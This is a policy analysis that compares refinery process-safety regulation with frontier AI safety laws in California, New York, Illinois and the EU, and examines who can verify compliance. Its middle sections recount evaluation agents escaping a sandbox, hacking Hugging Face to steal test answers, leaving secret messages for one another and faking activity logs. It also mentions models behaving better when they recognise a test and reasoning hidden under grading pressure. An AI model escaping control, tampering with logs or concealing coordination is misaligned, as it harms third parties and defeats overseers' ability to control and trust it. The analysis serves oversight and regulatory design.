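OSHA's local offices drew refineries in random order, so researchers could in principle have compared those inspected early with those still waiting, but there would have been too few accidents for a reliable comparison. If the country's 150 or so refineries had 234 reportable accidents in 11 years, each averaged one about every seven years. At that rate, 40 refineries waiting two years for an inspection would have had about 11 accidents. If inspections prevented a quarter of accidents, 40 inspected refineries would have had eight or nine over the same period. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

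In 2019, EPA found that accident rates in places with safer-technology rules were no lower than the national rate, and it used this finding to justify repealing its own safer-technology requirement. In 2022, it decided that the evidence from New Jersey could not support any conclusion, because the state's plants in the relevant industries had no more than two accidents a year.

Counting less serious events would allow a better test. API also collects data on these, which it calls Tier 2 events, and refineries in its survey reported about three Tier 1 and Tier 2 events combined per refinery per year from 2021 to 2025. Two groups of 40 refineries would have about 250 events each in two years, enough to detect a 25% drop unless the events were heavily concentrated at a few sites. OSHA's current program still puts refineries in random order for inspection, so someone with each refinery's figures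 could try this. However, API publishes only national totals, and refineries might report more events after an inspection just because they had become more careful about reporting.

### What inspections do to ordinary injuries

Researchers can run this kind of test on ordinary inspections because injuries are common. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in high-injury industries, which Cal/OSHA had picked at random for inspection, with 409 similar workplaces that had not been inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent). Injury costs fell by 26 percent, and the study found no loss of jobs or sales.

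The inspected firms were selected at random, but the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they matched each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region. Because this comparison group was not random, the Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the study's evidence as moderate.

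The same researchers later studied a true lottery, following 13,251 high-injury workplaces from which federal OSHA chose at random whom to inspect between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that being chosen for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3 percent over about four years. The effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). For each workplace actually inspected, the reduction was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries. That figure is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had not been chosen within the next three years. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection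 over five years, a 9 percent reduction.

These studies make it likely that inspections prevent some ordinary injuries, but they provide little evidence about explosions. The federal lottery covered workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate, whereas refineries have one of the lowest rates in manufacturing. An inspector can also spot an unguarded machine much more easily than a thinning pipe.

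The results can be used to estimate what OSHA gave up by inspecting refineries instead of other workplaces. Each refinery inspection took as long as about 40 average ones. If the inspections in the lottery were of average length, OSHA could have used the time spent on one refinery inspection to prevent between 32 and 96 serious injuries elsewhere. The campaign was therefore a good use of inspectors only if it made major accidents less likely, the effect that is hardest to measure.

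### Publicity about violations

OSHA may be able to influence companies it never visits. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties reached a cutoff, generally $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. Workplaces fined just above the cutoff are probably much like those fined just below it, so which of them get a press release is close to random. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this to measure how a press release affected other workplaces.

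*Regulation by Shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that after an OSHA press release about one workplace's violations, later inspections found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within about five kilometers. An inspection usually reduces violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent. The effect of a press release weakened with distance but extended to 50 kilometers, according to Johnson's 2022 slides of the same title. Johnson estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. Injuries fell too, but companies improved only where unions were strong, probably because workers could use the publicity to demand changes.

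Johnson's findings are encouraging for refineries, since many are close together and have unions. The average proposed penalty in the refinery campaign was about $77,000, so many cases would have been above the cutoff. But most of the violations Johnson counted were probably easier to correct than an undersized relief system. Texas City also got far more publicity than any ordinary OSHA case, yet BP still had similar hazards at Toledo afterwards.

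### Laws that require planning

The closest parallel to the PSM standard in this research is management-based state laws that required factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found that plants under such laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar state programs and a 1990 federal law, also found strong evidence of an effect.

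This is evidence that mandatory planning does more than produce paperwork. However, both studies concern routine releases that factories report themselves, and according to the second, closer monitoring can raise or lower what they report. Wasted chemicals also cost a factory money every year, so a plan may reveal savings, whereas a refinery that replaces a corroding pipe early pays now to avoid an accident that may never happen.

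Research on EPA's accident reports is more relevant but does not test enforcement. *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* reviews studies of about 15,000 chemical facilities and their accidents from roughly mid-1994 to mid-2000. These studies correlate accidents with facility characteristics, so they cannot establish what caused the accidents.

### Inspectors, managers or the industry itself

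Supporters of more inspections can point to the faults that inspectors found. A refinery that corrects a relief valve set to open above its vessel's pressure rating is safer, even if the improvement never appears in accident statistics. But nobody knows how many of the faults would have led to an accident, and inspectors checked only a few units in each refinery.

Others think rules can do little unless a company's leaders take process safety seriously. In March 2010 the CSB's chairman, John Bresland, said accidents would stop only when every refinery made "the financial and human commitment" to process safety. Ten days later the Anacortes explosion killed seven people. Michael Wilson, who wrote a 2013 report on refinery safety for California's governor, partly blamed American refineries' high losses on a "compliance-driven focus on safety." If he is right, more citations could reinforce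 that focus. This view fits Texas City well, but it comes largely from studying companies that had accidents. It would be stronger if someone had shown that refineries without accidents were better led. Regulators can also influence leaders, as OSHA did when its 2010 agreement with BP tied the refinery manager's pay to safety deadlines.

A third explanation is pressure from insurers and the industry's own standards. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argues that insurance costs, higher wages for risky jobs and lawsuits give companies far stronger financial reasons to be safe than OSHA does. It puts the cost of workers' compensation insurance alone at nearly $72 billion a year. But these premiums depend largely on ordinary injuries, so a refinery with few falls may pay less even if its distillation tower is dangerous. Accident claims are a better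 incentive, though the prospect of paying more than $1.6 billion did not prevent the Texas City explosion.

The effects of industry and government efforts are also hard to separate. After an explosion injured 36 workers at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, in 2018, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that API write safety guidance for the kind of unit involved. AFPM then held 18 workshops on its own initiative, for more than 700 people from 76 refineries in the United States and Canada. If accidents in these units become rarer, both the industry and the board may deserve credit.

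## What do frontier AI laws require, and who can check?

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws requiring the companies that build the most powerful AI models to plan for catastrophic risks. The companies write much of the plan themselves and must then follow it, as refineries do under the PSM standard. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the EU's main enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's law take effect on January 1, 2027.

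### What California requires

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the leading AI companies to undergo yearly outside audits and have a way to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 had earlier included an audit requirement and let the attorney general write rules, but both provisions were removed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

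The final text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders can't easily check how much computing power a company used. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify which developers meet them.

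A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must also describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require the company to use any.

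SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law sets no limit on how much of this risk may remain.

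Companies can also change their frameworks without the state's approval. If a company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could drop a safeguard on March 1, release a model on March 10 and tell the public about the change on March 30. The public might learn of the change earlier from the model's transparency report, which has to summarize the steps the company took under the framework.

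| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The public | The company reviews it at least once a year |
| Transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments | The public | By the time the company releases a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
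| Report of a critical safety incident | The same office, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovering the incident |

The word "any" in the third row means that a company must summarize the assessments it makes, but the provision does not require it to make one. A company that made none might still be violating the requirement that its framework deal with internal use. Companies may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years, but the law does not require them to show those versions to the state.

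### Who can check in California

The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives. SB 53 doesn't give the agency the power to demand more documents, enter an office, test a model or order an audit. The attorney general can subpoena documents under the state's general investigative powers, but first needs some reason to open an investigation.

That reason may have to come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on each report. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But these protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk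 of critical safety incidents", so an engineer who notices that a test environment is insecure might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. "Illusion" is too strong, though, because the state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't. It also blocks new city and county rules on the subject, so no county can regulate AI companies the way Contra Costa County regulates refineries.

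Supporters of this approach, which they call "trust but verify", argue that companies have most of the expertise and so should design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 on these grounds, partly because the disclosures would inform later laws, but adds that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports this objection, since it lets the state punish false statements but provides few means of finding them.

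### New York and Illinois

New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The law originally required yearly independent audits and gave state officials a right to see unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the condition that the legislature rewrite it, and the amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 removed the audit requirement and brought the law close to California's SB 53. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

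New York did keep a dedicated regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the act and can write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must file a disclosure with the office every two years, naming their owners and contacts, and pay a share of its costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The fine for a missing or false filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. The payments toward the office's costs may matter more, because they fund the office whether or not it wins cases.

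New York's attorney general enforces the main duties. According to Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the law, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The New York State Senate's published version of the amended act has headings on reporting, violations and rulemaking, but none on inspection or testing.

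Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). But the audits and frameworks do not become mandatory until January 1, 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Because the developer hires the auditor, the law also relies on the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

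### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

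A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework and, before releasing each model, to send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its programming interface, or to its source code. Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with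 $10 billion in annual revenue, the limit is $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

| Power | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents beyond the required reports | Not under SB 53, but the attorney general has general subpoena powers | The new office can write rules | Yes |
| Enter offices | No | No section on it | No express power in the rules for these models |
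| Test a model | No | No section on it | Yes, directly or through appointed experts |
| Require an outside audit | No | No longer | It can order an expert evaluation, but no yearly audit |

On paper, the AI Office is by far the strongest of the three regulators. But as of December 2026 it had held its powers for only four months, and it needs staff who can evaluate a frontier model to use them well.

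### The first complaint

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

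OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, although an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

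The second answer is stronger. OpenAI could legally have amended its framework at any time, and doing so before the release would have left little room for dispute. Instead, the company interpreted its own rule and judged that its model fell outside it. A court could reject that interpretation, but only if the attorney general sued, and his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

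### The hack that nobody had to report

The more serious test came that summer, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It used agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) based on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the agents in a computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to OpenAI's test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

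The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions against their targets, according to a letter to OpenAI that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published. The letter also alleges that OpenAI did not know its agents had escaped until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, does so outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and does so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

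In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the test had not been designed to bring out this behavior, but they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An outside review in late August found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The review came after Snow's statement and makes the case for deception much stronger. The condition about catastrophic risk is still hard to meet, because the agents caused no injuries and only limited financial damage.

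A company can therefore learn that its models escape and attack third parties without having to tell California. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident. Even when an incident is reportable, the report needs to include little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. The EU's code might have worked better, since it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act's definition leaves out models still in development, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not cover its unreleased model.

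The hack could also have violated SB 53 by breaching OpenAI's own framework. Large developers have to follow their frameworks when they use models internally, whether or not an incident is reportable. Whether the hack was a breach would depend on the framework's wording, as the February dispute did. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

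### Older laws do the work

Officials have so far relied mostly on laws that are not specific to frontier models. On August 3, 2026, fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve 11 categories of documents and to stop the kind of test that led to the hack. They cited consumer protection and privacy laws. No attorney general from the three states with a frontier AI law signed the letter. Alabama followed with a subpoena, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

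California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been building an AI accountability program since at least February, when his office was investigating sexualized images made by xAI's chatbot, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He later opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says he was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy. He also has leverage over OpenAI because it accepted binding security commitments in 2025, when his office cleared its corporate restructuring.

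The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The commission then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to an Axios report that month. It can use its authority over unfair or deceptive practices to obtain internal documents that SB 53 doesn't require companies to hand over. But a company that made no promises about a particular danger would be harder to accuse of deception.

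### Proposed changes and federal opposition

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, responded to the hack by asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside the companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes the order and two new audit laws. One creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow the development of advanced AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

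Federal law could still override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission asked in 2025 whether it could preempt state rules. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed that idea, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law to replace the state laws.

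### Outside checks by invitation

Much of what the public knows about safety inside these companies comes from reviewers they chose to let in. The most active is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which wrote the August review of the OpenAI hack with another research group, Redwood Research. OpenAI limited the review to activity from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular behavior in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, they could describe the agents' actions in detail but said little about the company's own failures.

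METR had more freedom with Anthropic, whose risk report argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

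METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the published report, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that an outside reviewer with access to confidential material can find what disclosure alone does not reveal.

The second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on November 5. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also said that the company's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be a legitimate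 reason, but readers have to take METR's word for the main finding.

In both reviews, METR criticized the company that had given it access, so it was evidently willing to risk losing that access. But Anthropic had no legal duty to let METR in, and no regulator has to act on METR's findings.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, a tool that British refinery regulators would recognize. It now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

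SB 53 ties public transparency reports to a model's release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The review before staff use addresses this gap. OpenAI also said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It made these changes after a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

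OpenAI had already acted on its own thresholds. In August it paused some internal work on a model called Astra after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, Fortune (2026) reported. Unlike a British refinery, OpenAI does not need a regulator to accept its safety case. SB 53 binds OpenAI to the commitments in its published framework until the company changes them, but California has no power to judge whether the arguments behind them are sound.

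## Which refinery problems would recur with AI safety plans?

Most of the refinery problems would recur with AI safety plans, and some already have. Like OSHA's PSM standard, the frontier AI laws are management-based, meaning they hold a company to its own plan. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) puts almost all Western AI regulation so far in this category.

### Practice and paperwork

Gaps between plan and practice have started to appear at AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, lists several lapses in its section headings. Unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring, and Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. These lapses did not necessarily break Anthropic's published framework. Anthropic also appears to have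 disclosed them itself, whereas outsiders learned how operators started the tower at Texas City only after the explosion.

Vague promises are also likely to recur. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in July 2025 that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for the plans. The attorney general could much more easily prove that a developer broke a promise to run four named tests and stop at a stated score than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. OSHA ran into this problem at Toledo, where BP had only promised to "consider" protecting nine buildings.

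Unresolved findings could be a bigger problem for AI developers than for refineries. OSHA's rule requires refineries to resolve a hazard analysis team's recommendations, but SB 53 has no similar requirement. If an outside reviewer tells a developer that its monitoring is weak, the law sets no deadline for a reply. Developers have less excuse for delay, though, because they can often change their monitoring in days or weeks, while Chevron had to wait years for a shutdown to replace a pipe.

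### Auditors and inspectors

Under most current proposals, AI developers would still hire their own auditors. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that a Massachusetts Senate proposal would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. That is more often than the three-year audits at refineries, but frequent audits don't remove the incentive that led auditors in Gujarat, hired by the plants they audited, to report false readings.

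The terms of access matter as well as the fee. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. California's new audit laws should also help. One sets independence standards for AI auditors, and the other requires certified verification organizations to have "sufficient technical expertise", in the words of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

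Finding that expertise will be hard because few people have it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends that regulators employ their own machine learning specialists to verify companies' claims, and that officials wait before taking jobs at AI companies. One contributor to the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi helped write has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another contributor now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, so the state can sometimes recruit such people too.

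The state would not need many inspectors. If ten companies qualified as large developers and each got 1,000 hours of inspection a year, about what OSHA spent on an average refinery inspection, six full-time inspectors could do the work. Inspecting each company three times a year at that length would take about 17. OSHA never had this advantage, because its standard covers more than 25,000 sites.

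### Models below the threshold

SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

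Anthropic's figure and California's seem to measure the same thing. According to the thread, an Anthropic researcher said the company's count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its answers, just as California's includes fine-tuning.

Whether these models escape the law depends on whether its duties cover all of a frontier developer's models or only its frontier models. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. Anthropic probably qualifies, since Kaplan said only that "most" of its models were below it. But the duties apply to frontier models. A developer's framework has to cover its frontier models, and the developer must provide a transparency report when it releases a "new frontier model", according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*. The definition of catastrophic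 risk, which National Law Review reproduces, also concerns only what a frontier model might do.

Although the law covers developers, nearly all its obligations apply to individual models. A large developer can apparently release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without a transparency report, however capable the model is. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the duty as a report "for each released model", but the enacted text is narrower. A company could promise in its framework to treat its smaller models the same way. If it broke that promise, the attorney general might argue that it had violated the law, and the company would reply that the law never required that treatment.

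Chemical thresholds have a similar flaw, but 10,000 pounds of butane are as dangerous now as in 1992, while a model trained with 10^26 operations becomes more dangerous as training methods improve. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, guesses that methods that became available in 2026 roughly tripled what a given amount of computing can achieve. If he is right, a model that used to need 3 × 10^26 operations now needs 10^26, which is no longer above California's threshold.

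Nesov's own estimates illustrate how hard it is for outsiders to estimate how much computation a model took. He had thought that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's statement, he guessed that versions 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26.

The legislature could lower the threshold to 10^25, the figure in the EU's AI Act. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the same figure in a federal proposal because it could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said the threshold was about 100 times below the level of leading models. Kaplan's statement, four days later, suggests the gap is less than tenfold for most recent Claude models. Sacks's worry about cost is reasonable, but a revenue test like California's would address most of it.

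Another remedy would be to apply the duties to every general-purpose model that a large developer trains. This would close most of the gap without anyone having to find the right compute threshold, though a company with no model above 10^26 operations would still be exempt. The legislature can consider this change each year when the state reviews the definitions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

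AI has no equivalent of the American Petroleum Institute's guide to relief valves. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. This could one day work like the PSM standard's rule on accepted engineering practice, but for now there is little to incorporate. OSHA lost the argument over the 3 percent limit at Toledo, but it at least had a published limit to cite.

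AI hazards are also harder to measure than refinery hazards. Chevron's engineers could estimate how long a pipe would last from its wall thickness, and their main mistake was measuring in the wrong places. AI developers don't have as good a measurement. One candidate is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The same article reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The improvement in OpenAI's scores on capability tests has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

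Tests of the finished model have limits too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) objects to comparing AI tests with crash tests for cars. Engineers understand what causes the damage in a crash, so they know that a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed. Nobody has such a theory for AI models, so a model can pass a test and still behave dangerously in daily use. A model may also recognize a test and behave better during it, whereas inspecting a pipe doesn't change its thickness.

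This objection is strong against rules that rely on test scores. It is weaker against the refinery comparison, because most of the failures at Texas City and Richmond came from people failing to follow procedures or act on advice, rather than from ignorance of the physics. Anacortes, where the published limit for carbon steel was unreliable, is a better refinery parallel for poorly understood AI hazards.

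AI companies can also rewrite their own frameworks, which contain much of what binds them. A refinery can weaken its internal standards, but OSHA's PSM standard still applies to it.

An AI regulator would have one advantage over a refinery inspector, because most of what a developer does leaves a digital record, which is easier to check than the inside of a pipe. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every computing job, including the type of work, user, model and hours of chip time, and let independent auditors check the log. Dean and Larsen argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to mislead the auditors.

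Records help only if someone looks at them. Texas City's computers had recorded the irregular startups for five years. AI agents can also tamper with logs, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack, so an auditor would need copies that the agents could not reach.

### Inspecting one commitment

Suppose a developer's framework says, "We evaluate every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before internal deployment." An inspector with the power to demand records could ask for lists and choose samples from them, as OSHA's refinery teams did. The lists would cover every version of every model the company trained in the past year, the computing power used to train each one, and the people and automated systems that could use it.

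For each version in the sample, the inspector would request:

- the access log, to find out when anyone outside the testing team could first use the model
- the raw test results, with dates, settings and an identifier for the exact version
- the framework in force on that day, with any later changes
- the record of who approved access, and any exceptions they allowed

Companies can produce this kind of material. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also used non-public evidence from the company's internal tests and monitoring.

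The inspector should interview the engineer who ran the tests, the person who opened access, and several employees who used the model in its first week. Those employees know when they actually started using it and have no reason to defend the test schedule. If SB 53's whistleblower protections did not cover these employees, the state's general whistleblower law should.

The records could show any of the following:

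| What the inspector finds | Breach? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Staff got access on March 3, and testing began on March 10 | Yes | The dates are enough |
| The company tested the model on March 1, trained it for another week, and then gave it to staff | Unclear | The framework does not say how much extra training makes a new model |
| Forty engineers used the model for their own work while testing continued | Unclear | It depends on the meaning of "internal deployment" |
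| The tests found a dangerous ability, and staff got access anyway | Not of this sentence | The company promised to evaluate the model, not to withhold it |
| The company ran one short, easy test | Probably not | No accepted practice defines an adequate test |
| The company deleted the sentence on March 2 and staff got access on March 3 | Probably not | It has 30 days to publish the change |
| Training took 9 × 10^25 operations | No | The model is not a frontier model |

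The attorney general has an easy case only when a test is late, because proving it requires just comparing two dates. Similarly, the firefighting water citations at Toledo succeeded because a required document did not exist.

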